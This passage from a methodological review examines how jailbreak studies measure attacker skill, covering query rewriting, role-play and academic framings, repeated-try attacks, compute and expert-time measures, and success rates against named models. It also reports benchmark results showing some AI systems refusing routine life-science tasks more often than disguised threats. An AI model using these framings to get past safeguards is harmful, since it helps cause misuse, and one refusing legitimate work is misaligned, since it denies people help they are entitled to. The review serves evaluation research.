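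The enhancement instruction is a bigger problem. Gemini had to keep the harmful intent and add specialised detail, which fits the criterion, but it also had to make the query longer and more covert, with greater "potential impact". Enhancement therefore changed the wording, framing and content together, and may have changed the request as well, because someone who asks for a more damaging plan differs from the original asker in more than knowledge.

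### What enhancement did to the results

Shukla and colleagues sent the test set to 15 open-weight models. With no jailbreak, 50 per cent of complex queries led to a harmful response, compared with 39 per cent of simple ones. They also tested programs that learn by trial and error which of 70 published jailbreaks to use. Across those jailbreaks, the gap between complex and simple queries averaged about 9 percentage points and reached 26 for some.

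Comparing the complex queries with the simple ones can't establish the abstract's claim that "adding complexity to queries raises the attack success rate", because the two groups contain different queries, possibly with a different mix of topics. The simple queries also come largely from public benchmarks, which developers may have used when training their models to refuse, while many of the complex ones were new. Some of the 11-point gap could therefore come from how familiar the queries were.

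The judge adds to the uncertainty. It compared each response with the query before any jailbreak was applied, which is sensible for testing jailbreaks. But when a query had been enhanced, the judge used the enhanced version instead of the plain one. A response could therefore count as harmful for meeting a demand that the enhancement had added.

The researchers could have made a much better comparison by matching each simple query with its own enhanced version, which would have removed any difference in topic. They had 384 such pairs, most of which should have remained in the test set. Someone would still have needed to read the pairs to check whether the enhancement had changed the request.

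### Rewriting prompts that had already failed

An earlier result looks much stronger. In 2024, the researchers who ran the 92-person experiment took 766 failed prompts from it and had one language model reword each prompt repeatedly while a second model scored GPT-3.5's replies. After rewording, 729 of the prompts (95.2 per cent) got GPT-3.5 to write the fake news story. The other 37 still failed after 100 rounds. All 37 were short, simple prompts from the stage when participants were asking directly, and the researchers suggest that such prompts also needed something like a fictional setting.

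As on Crucible, persistence alone could explain much of this, since an independent 3 per cent chance of success in each round would produce a 95.2 per cent success rate within 100 rounds. The result shows that a program that keeps trying could turn most failed human attempts into successes against that model. It doesn't show how much the rewriting helped, because the researchers didn't report what would have happened if they had sent the failed prompts again unchanged.

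Making prompts longer may not help much on its own. In the same work, the length of existing jailbreak prompts correlated only weakly with their success rate (0.21), accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation.

Deatc's bachelor's thesis, *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Code* (2024), found that rewriting can also backfire. Deatc sent 200 requests about software and cybersecurity to Dolphin-Mixtral, a model whose makers had deliberately left out safety training. Deatc then expanded requests that the model had refused or answered with a warning, adding context and replacing words such as "phishing" with descriptions.

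The thesis counts a harmful answer with a warning separately from one without. The right-hand column below combines them:

| Category | Harmful without a warning, before → after | Harmful with or without a warning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 0% → 38% | 58% → 92% |
| Attacks on other AI models | 0% → 94% | 100% → 100% |
| Phishing | 0% → 50% | 17% → 67% |
| Biased code | 0% → 0% | 100% → 50% |

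The largest increase, for attacks on other AI models, came entirely from lost warnings, since the model had already given harmful answers to all of those requests. For biased code, expansion halved the share of harmful answers. Deatc attributes this to the requests having no alarming words to replace, so the added context only gave the model more signs of bad intent. That is plausible, but the expansion changed vocabulary and context together, and testing the explanation would require changing them separately. The groups may also have been tiny, since the percentages would fit as few as six requests for phishing and two for biased code.

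Both studies rewrote only prompts that hadn't fully succeeded. A prompt that has failed can't do any worse, so the results don't show whether rewriting makes working prompts less effective. The decline for biased code was visible in Deatc only because its selection included prompts that had received answers with warnings.

### A matched design

Writing every version of a request from the same specification can avoid some of these problems in a benchmark. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) starts with 24 scenarios of biomedical misuse and fixes the goal and the amount of technical detail requested in each. It then presents each scenario in four framings: a role-play, an academic document, a historical record and a list of smaller questions. Each framing has five variants, for a total of 480 prompts.

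They sent all the prompts to five commercial systems and graded the responses on four levels: a refusal, general concepts, relevant technical detail, and a complete procedure. The main measure is the share of responses with at least relevant technical detail, which ranged from 9.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0 per cent for Qwen 3.7 Max. It also varied with the framing:

| Framing | Average of five systems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
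|---|---|---|---|
| Academic document | 43.2% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| List of smaller questions | 40.7% | 38.3% | 67.5% |
| Historical record | 34.7% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Role-play | 25.8% | 33.3% | 19.2% |

Every row uses the same 24 scenarios, so differences in topic can't explain these results. The framing changed the rate by 48 percentage points for DeepSeek but only 5 for Gemini. Testing with role-play alone would have made DeepSeek look safer than Gemini, while testing with academic documents alone would have made Gemini look safer.

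The academic framing may lead partly because a methods section normally contains quantities and procedures. A model that answers may therefore give more detail in that format than in a role-play, even if it is no more likely to answer.

BioDisclose compares different framings but has no plain version of each request, so it can't show whether any framing works better than asking openly. All of its prompts are written as if by a user with some scientific background, so it varies something close to adversarial skill while holding domain expertise roughly constant. FrankensteinBench's enhancement, by contrast, was mainly meant to add domain expertise.

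Zhu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios instead of single prompts, because the 20 prompts about each scenario aren't independent. If a model has little information about one scenario, all 20 prompts are likely to fail together. For Gemini's overall rate of 36.7 per cent, this method gives an interval from 24.8 to 49.0 per cent. Treating all 480 prompts as independent would give about 32 to 41 per cent, which is far too narrow.

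Whether the prompts are treated as independent can change a conclusion. DeepSeek's overall rate was 12.5 points higher than Gemini's. If the prompts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. But when Zhu and colleagues compared the two systems scenario by scenario and corrected for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

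### Testing whether a rewrite makes a difference

A sound test of rewriting would send each plain query and its rewrite to the same model the same number of times and compare the responses. Before anyone sees the responses, a reviewer would check that both versions ask for the same thing. For specialised content, the reviewer has to know the subject. When Shukla and colleagues asked their students how harmful the queries were, 15 per cent of the answers were "not harmful", and in about 69 per cent of those cases the student also reported not knowing enough to have written the query. Some of those queries may have been harmless, but a student who doesn't understand a query can't judge whether it is.

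The judge should see the response and the original goal, but not which version of the query produced the response. BioDisclose comes close to this. Its human annotators saw the scenario's fixed goal and a list of five critical details, and marked which details the response disclosed. They didn't see the automatic scoring program's label. Complete blinding is hard because a response written as a thesis chapter reveals the framing, but an editor could remove the most obvious signs.

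Suppose the museum has 200 quiz questions and wants to know whether specialised content makes its chatbot leak more answers. A tester writes a plain request for each answer, then a rewrite with more technical content. A response is unsafe if it reveals a quiz answer. These results are invented:

| | Unsafe after rewriting | Safe after rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe before** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
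| **Safe before** | 32 | 156 | 188 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The leak rate rises from 6 to 20 per cent, but the totals hide the fact that rewriting also stopped four leaks. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results like these, uses only the pairs whose result changed. Chatbots give somewhat random replies, so a few results would change even if the tester sent the same message twice. If rewriting made no difference, however, about as many pairs should change in one direction as in the other. The test measures how far the changes depart from an even split:

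(32 − 4)² ÷ (32 + 4) = 784 ÷ 36 ≈ 21.8

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce a value of 21.8 or more about three times in a million.

Now suppose the reviewer, who has read all 200 pairs without seeing the responses, finds ten rewrites that had drifted to a different and easier quiz question. All ten turn out to be among the 32 new leaks. Without them, 22 pairs changed from safe to unsafe and 4 changed the other way:

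(22 − 4)² ÷ (22 + 4) = 324 ÷ 26 ≈ 12.5

Among the remaining 190 pairs, the leak rate rises from 6.3 to 15.8 per cent. This increase of 9.5 percentage points is about a third smaller than the earlier estimate of 14, but it is still strong evidence that rewriting matters.

The reviewer has to check every pair, including those that stayed safe, because removing changed requests only from the successes would make rewriting look less effective than it is. Changed requests among the 156 pairs that were safe both times affect the percentages but not McNemar's statistic.

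If the tester had rewritten only the plain requests that failed, as the two earlier studies did, the table would have had no top row. It would have shown 32 changes for the worse and none for the better, and the tester would have missed the four leaks that rewriting stopped. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs were ten rewrites each of 20 plain requests, the tester would have to analyse them by request, as BioDisclose does by scenario.

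If the technical versions are also longer and more polite, even a clear difference in the model's responses wouldn't show which change caused it. To separate the effects, the tester could write three more versions of each request, one with only better wording, one with only a new framing and one with only more specialised content, and compare each with the plain one.

### Adding legitimate expert questions

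A system could pass such a test by refusing everything that sounds technical. To detect this, a tester also needs questions that an expert would have good reason to ask.

For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 subject experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research in the life sciences, and 46 red-team tasks, which look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. The hazard is usually in an attached file, such as a protein sequence, and becomes clear only when the model analyses the file. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent.

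Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused legitimate work more often than hidden threats. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), so the systems that stopped the most threats were mostly those that refused more of everything. Testing only the red-team tasks would have made these systems look better at recognising danger than they were.

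Most refusals came from the provider's filters rather than from the model. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model refused only 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology. The results are consistent with this, but the study's design made them likely, because the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obviously alarming terms, while many of the routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen".

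Rewriting a query to sound more expert could make an attack more successful on one system and less successful on another. In FrankensteinBench, specialised queries got more harmful answers, but the targets were open-weight models with no provider's filter in front of them. On a commercial system, a filter might block the same vocabulary before the model sees it. In BioDisclose, the provider's safeguards blocked 93 of the 480 prompts sent to GPT-5.6-Sol. Testers should therefore record whether the filter or the model refused.

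The two sets in BioSecBench-Refusal differ in many ways besides their purpose, and the tasks in one aren't matched one to one with those in the other. Wintermute and colleagues warn that the routine tasks aren't "perfectly safe", so refusing one isn't always a mistake. How many refusals are acceptable depends on whether the system serves the general public or verified scientists.

A rewriting test could pair each forbidden expert query with a legitimate one that uses similar vocabulary. For the museum, a technical request for a quiz answer might be paired with a question about how sailors read the scale on a backstaff. Suppose a new filter cuts leaks among the 200 rewritten requests from 40 to 10, but raises refusals among 200 legitimate questions from 10 to 120. The quiz would be more secure, but the guide would refuse most of the legitimate technical questions about the exhibits.

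### Whether an unskilled person could use the answer

If an unskilled person uses a language model to rewrite a plain question as a specialist would ask it, the answer will probably suit a specialist. FrankensteinBench's judge checked whether a response contained enough information to enable the harmful activity, but not who could follow the response.

Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAK EASY*, asked what makes a harmful answer useful to people without specialised knowledge. They took ten harmful questions with answers and had GPT-4 write 16 versions of each answer, covering every combination of four qualities. An answer could be actionable (with clear steps), informative (with relevant detail), coherent and concise, or lack any of these. Twenty annotators rated the 160 answers, and their ratings of harm depended mostly on how informative and actionable the answers were. Chan and colleagues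 combined these two qualities into a measure called HarmScore. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores

HarmScore = √(actionability × informativeness)

Trained models score a response's actionability and informativeness from 0 to 1. HarmScore is the square root of the product of these two scores, so a response needs both qualities to score high. Clear steps with hardly any relevant detail might score 0.9 for actionability and 0.1 for informativeness, which gives a HarmScore of √0.09 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average.

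HarmScore's equal weighting of informativeness and actionability is questionable, because informativeness influenced the annotators' ratings about four times as much. As a general measure of harm, HarmScore is also no real improvement on asking a good language model whether an attack succeeded. When Chan and colleagues had 27 graduate students judge 360 responses, the students' judgements correlated at 0.726 with HarmScore and 0.723 with GPT-4o's verdicts. HarmScore did slightly better than GPT-4o on chemical questions but worse on misinformation, where the user wants a finished text rather than instructions.

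HarmScore is more useful as a second measure alongside the success rate, since one can be high when the other is low. Chan and colleagues found high success rates but comparatively low HarmScores on AdvBench, a set of general harmful instructions, and the reverse on MedSafetyBench, a set of medical requests. A rewrite that adds specialised content might likewise raise one measure without the other, and a tester who reported only the success rate would miss this.

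HarmScore can rate a response too high or too low. It prioritizes relevance over correctness, so a detailed answer can score highly despite a serious mistake that a novice would miss. Any response that contains a stock refusal phrase scores 0, even if the model goes on to give the information. BioDisclose handles this better because it grades such responses by what they disclose.

The annotators and students read the answers but didn't try to use them, so HarmScore measures how useful an answer looks. Testing whether unskilled people can use the answers would take something like an uplift trial, with a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. Suppose a technical rewrite gets the museum's chatbot to reply "Davis quadrant", another name for the backstaff. The judge would record a leak, and the retired ship's officer would have her answer, but a child who looked for that name in the display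 case wouldn't find it, because the labels all say "backstaff".

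## Measuring attacker strength instead of labelling it

The labels "novice" and "expert" divide a continuous range into two groups, and studies put the cutoff in different places. Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by varying something measurable about the attacker, such as a test score, the number of tries or the hours worked, and recording how the attack success rate changes. Readers can then look up the success rate for the kind of attacker they are worried about. This only helps if the measured quantity is related to skill.

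### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another. The first version, from May 2025, covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and the February 2026 revision covers more than 600, with 29 targets. The attacking models followed procedures designed to mimic human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, which was also the source of PersonaTeaming's seed queries.

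The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to chemistry. Attack success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's exam score and fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

To predict success against a given target, the study uses the logit, a function that stretches differences near 0 and 1:

logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

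capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = slope × capability gap + intercept

Each target has its own slope and intercept. Suppose the attacker scores 0.60 and the target 0.80. Their logits are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. If this target had a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 0.5 (both invented), the logit of the success rate would be 1.5 × (−0.98) + 0.5 = −0.97, which is a success rate of 27 per cent. An attacker that scored 0.80 would succeed 62 per cent of the time, and one that scored 0.90, 85 per cent.

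With only 50 requests per pair, a measured rate near 50 per cent could be off by 14 percentage points. The 600 pairs also reuse the same few dozen models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 600 separate experiments would.

### Whether an exam score measures adversarial skill

MMLU-Pro has no questions about getting round a refusal, but Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' scores on its social science questions predicted success better than their science scores did. They conclude that developers should measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. This makes sense for attacks that work through conversation. But models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so a better test would compare attackers with equal overall scores and different strengths.

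Adversarial skill can also change while general ability stays the same. The tactic cards in Morasso and colleagues' experiment made an attacking model much more successful, but they would not have raised its score on a test of general knowledge.

The target's exam score is also an incomplete measure of how well it resists attacks. Several early Llama models didn't fit the trend, probably because of safety training, since two models with the same score may have had very different amounts of it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Risk Under Pressure*. They used one attacking model against versions of Tulu 3, an open model, saved after successive stages of training. Within ten tries, the attacker succeeded on 42 per cent of requests after the first stage, 75 per cent after the second and 79 per cent after the third. All three versions are the same size, and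 developers add the later stages to make a model better, so a growing gap in the target's favour should have made the attacks fail more often.

A target's slope and intercept can account for some of this, but only after someone has attacked that target many times. A new model's exam score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks.

### The forecast for human red-teamers

Panfilov and colleagues also model human red-teamers as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. They therefore expect human success to decline as models improve, and warn that people may become ineffective against future models.

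The figure of 0.898 matches the expert accuracy that "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimated for MMLU, an older and easier exam. That estimate used strong candidates' results in each field's own exams, and guesses where there were no results. It describes a panel of specialists better than it describes one person, and many good jailbreakers would presumably score far lower.

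The forecast depends heavily on which score is used for human attackers, because the logit stretches differences near the top of the scale. Suppose a target scores 0.90, with the same invented slope and intercept as before. If human attackers are scored at 0.898, their predicted success rate is 61 per cent. If the same attackers are scored at 0.70, it is 18 per cent, even though their skill at jailbreaking hasn't changed.

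A fixed score also doesn't account for people learning and using tools. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its designers' exam scores are a poor measure of what they can do with it.

Recent results fit the direction of the forecast, since some systems have become much harder for people to break, but they don't fit the explanation as well. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested attacks specified by one experienced red-teamer on four companies' flagship models. It found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in the models' general ability are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *AI Security Leaderboard* credits the most robust models' developers with more than a year of work on several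 layers of safeguards. The zero counts don't show that people can't break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the red-teamer's attacks were fixed in advance and never adapted to a model's replies.

### How persistence can look like skill

Persistence could account for much of the gap in the 92-person experiment and on Crucible, and a simple formula shows how. Suppose each try has a probability p of success, and no try affects another. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. So

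chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success per try (p = 0.05) has a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance per try (p = 0.20) who stops after five tries has a 67 per cent chance. A study that recorded only whether each person eventually succeeded would therefore rank the weaker attacker first. The capability-gap study avoids this problem by giving every attacker the same limit of 25 tries, but its success rates still describe attackers who can keep trying up to that limit.

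Equal limits are not standard practice. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same requests and judges but let each attack method keep its original search settings, so one method may get many more tries than another. Even with equal limits, a success on the first try counts the same as a success on the last. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that falls as a successful attack takes more steps, but in its experiments the penalty never exceeds 20 per cent. An attack that always succeeds but uses every allowed step would score 0.8, higher than one that succeeds immediately on 75 per cent of requests and fails on the rest, though an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the second.

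*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure:

cost per success = average effort spent per request ÷ attack success rate

If tries are independent and the attacker stops after succeeding, this equals 1 ÷ p, regardless of the attacker's limit on tries. The persistent attacker above needs 20 tries per success and the more effective one needs 5, so the measure correctly ranks the second as stronger.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who reads the replies may improve, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. An attacker who repeats the same idea may be wasting time, because whatever stopped the first version will probably stop the tenth. A provider may also notice the attempts and close the account.

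Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a visitor wants several answers from the maritime museum's quiz, and each try has a 10 per cent chance of success on half of the questions and no chance on the other half. The average chance per try is still 5 per cent, as before, but after 25 tries on each question the visitor can expect answers to only 46 per cent of them, compared with 72 per cent if every question had a 5 per cent chance. More tries cannot raise the share above 50 per cent, because half of the questions never succeed.

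In this case, counting tries per success no longer removes the effect of persistence. The average is about 22 tries if the visitor gives up on a question after 5, and about 37 if she gives up after 25, because she tries the impossible questions more times. The more patient visitor looks less skilled, although she writes the same messages. To detect this, a tester needs to record the result of every try on every question and plot how success grows with the number of tries.

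### Counting computation

Tries can differ enormously in cost. One may consist of pasting a request into a published template, while another may involve running the target model more than a hundred times to choose a few characters. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations that each attack requires. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where a system's "work factor" is the amount of computation needed to break it. Running a language model takes roughly

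operations = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the model's internal numerical settings and tokens are the pieces of text it processes. The researchers add up the cost of running the target, the judge and any attacking model. They then plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation used so far. One summary of this curve is the computation at which half of the requests have succeeded.

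They ran three kinds of attack, with up to ten steps each, on ten small open-weight models. These results are for the smallest and largest versions of Qwen 2.5, with computation in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Success, 0.5 billion parameters | Computation for 50% success | Success, 7 billion parameters | Computation for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published templates | 99% | 8.2 | 94% | 22.8 |
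| Rewriting by another model | 99% | 15.5 | 97% | 38.9 |
| Search using the target's internals | 99% | 20.0 | 73% | 399.7 |

On the smaller model, the templates and the search succeed equally often but need different amounts of computation. On the larger one, the templates succeed more often than the search and need less than a sixteenth of the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that making a model larger protects it well against attacks that need a lot of computation, but poorly against those that need little.

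Part of that protection comes from measuring the search in compute. The search takes 20 times as much compute on the larger model, but that model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. The drop in success from 99 to 73 per cent is better evidence that the larger model is more resistant.

The absolute figures should also be read with caution. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per response, which takes 32 trillion operations by the formula above. That is nearly four times the total in the first row for the smaller model.

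Computation is a poor measure of skill. The attack here that uses the least computation relies on templates a novice could copy, while the one that uses the most requires programming and access to a model's internals. The amount of computation leaves out the thinking needed to invent the templates. It can show which attacks a person could run with a given computing budget, but not whether they would know how to run them.

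The results also suggest that attackers can't all be placed on one scale of strength. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. That training lowered the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98 to 75 per cent but raised that of the search from 36 to 67 per cent, so which version is safer depends on the attacker. They suggest this happened because the extra training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that the search produces. For the version with extra training, the computation needed for 50 per cent success with templates also differed about fivefold between kinds of harm.

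More computation doesn't always help attackers. When the researchers took strings that had worked on a small model and tried them on a larger one, the success rate rose quickly with computation at first, then levelled off at about 15 per cent. Howe, Mckenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that success kept improving more smoothly as attackers used more computation, even against models trained to resist attacks. The two results are compatible because an attacker who can keep searching against the real target can learn from each failure, which isn't possible when reusing finished strings.

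### What an expert adds to a random search

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer to isolating skill, because it compares random search with an expert's choices from the same components. The team collected 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand, choosing components that tended to work in practice. The tests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak in a field if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of 72 requests. To save money, the team dropped attacks that did badly on smaller samples.

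The ratio in the last column takes account of the different numbers of attacks:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Expert rate ÷ random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |

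*AI Security Leaderboard* bases its "roughly an order of magnitude" on the raw counts, which differ by factors of 6 and 13. The expert had half as many attacks, so the raw counts understate how much better each expert attack was.

The expert's jailbreaks also worked in more fields. Most of the random ones worked in only one, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more. Their higher success rates could alone explain this, since an attack that does better everywhere will pass the 75 per cent mark in more fields. The two sets of attacks did well and badly on nearly the same combinations of model and field, with a rank correlation of 0.93. FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively and didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. But the expert had to use the same components as the program and spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies, which left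 little room to find anything new.

The experiment therefore measures one part of adversarial skill, choosing techniques that work well together. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from only one red-teamer. Another might have chosen worse techniques, or done much better if allowed to adapt to the model's replies.

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover only the cost of the random search, not the value of this skill. The search cost $278 per universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly five times as much as for Grok 4.5. For the two models where it found no universal jailbreaks, the figures are minimum estimates. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It could also be zero, in which case no amount of spending on this search would produce a universal jailbreak.

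### Hours of expert time

Measuring attacker strength in expert time includes the thinking that a measure of computation leaves out. The best-known example is the AI Security Institute's two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, one of which took ten minutes and the other more than seven hours. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the difference as 40-fold. It limits the claim to the strongest safeguards and certain categories of request, and adds that the Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Computer Weekly described the finding more broadly, reporting that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations".

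A ratio of two discovery times is very uncertain if each time comes from a single discovery. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, so that luck plays a large part in how long it takes. Observed times of ten minutes and seven hours would then be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true ratio from about 1 to 1,600. The later system took a new technique to break, which is stronger evidence than the ratio that it was harder to break.

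The hours needed to break a system also depend on who is attacking it. An expert who has just broken one system may bring useful ideas to the next, which would make the later system look weaker than it is. A team can reduce this problem by having several experts attack the systems in different orders. It can also report how many experts failed to break each system within the time limit, as well as how long the others took.

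Discovering a jailbreak can take much longer than using it. If the museum's curator spends seven hours finding a series of questions that gets the chatbot to reveal the quiz answers, then posts the questions online, a child can copy them in a few minutes. To learn how well the chatbot would resist ordinary visitors once the questions are public, a tester would have to give them to people without the curator's skills and time those people separately.
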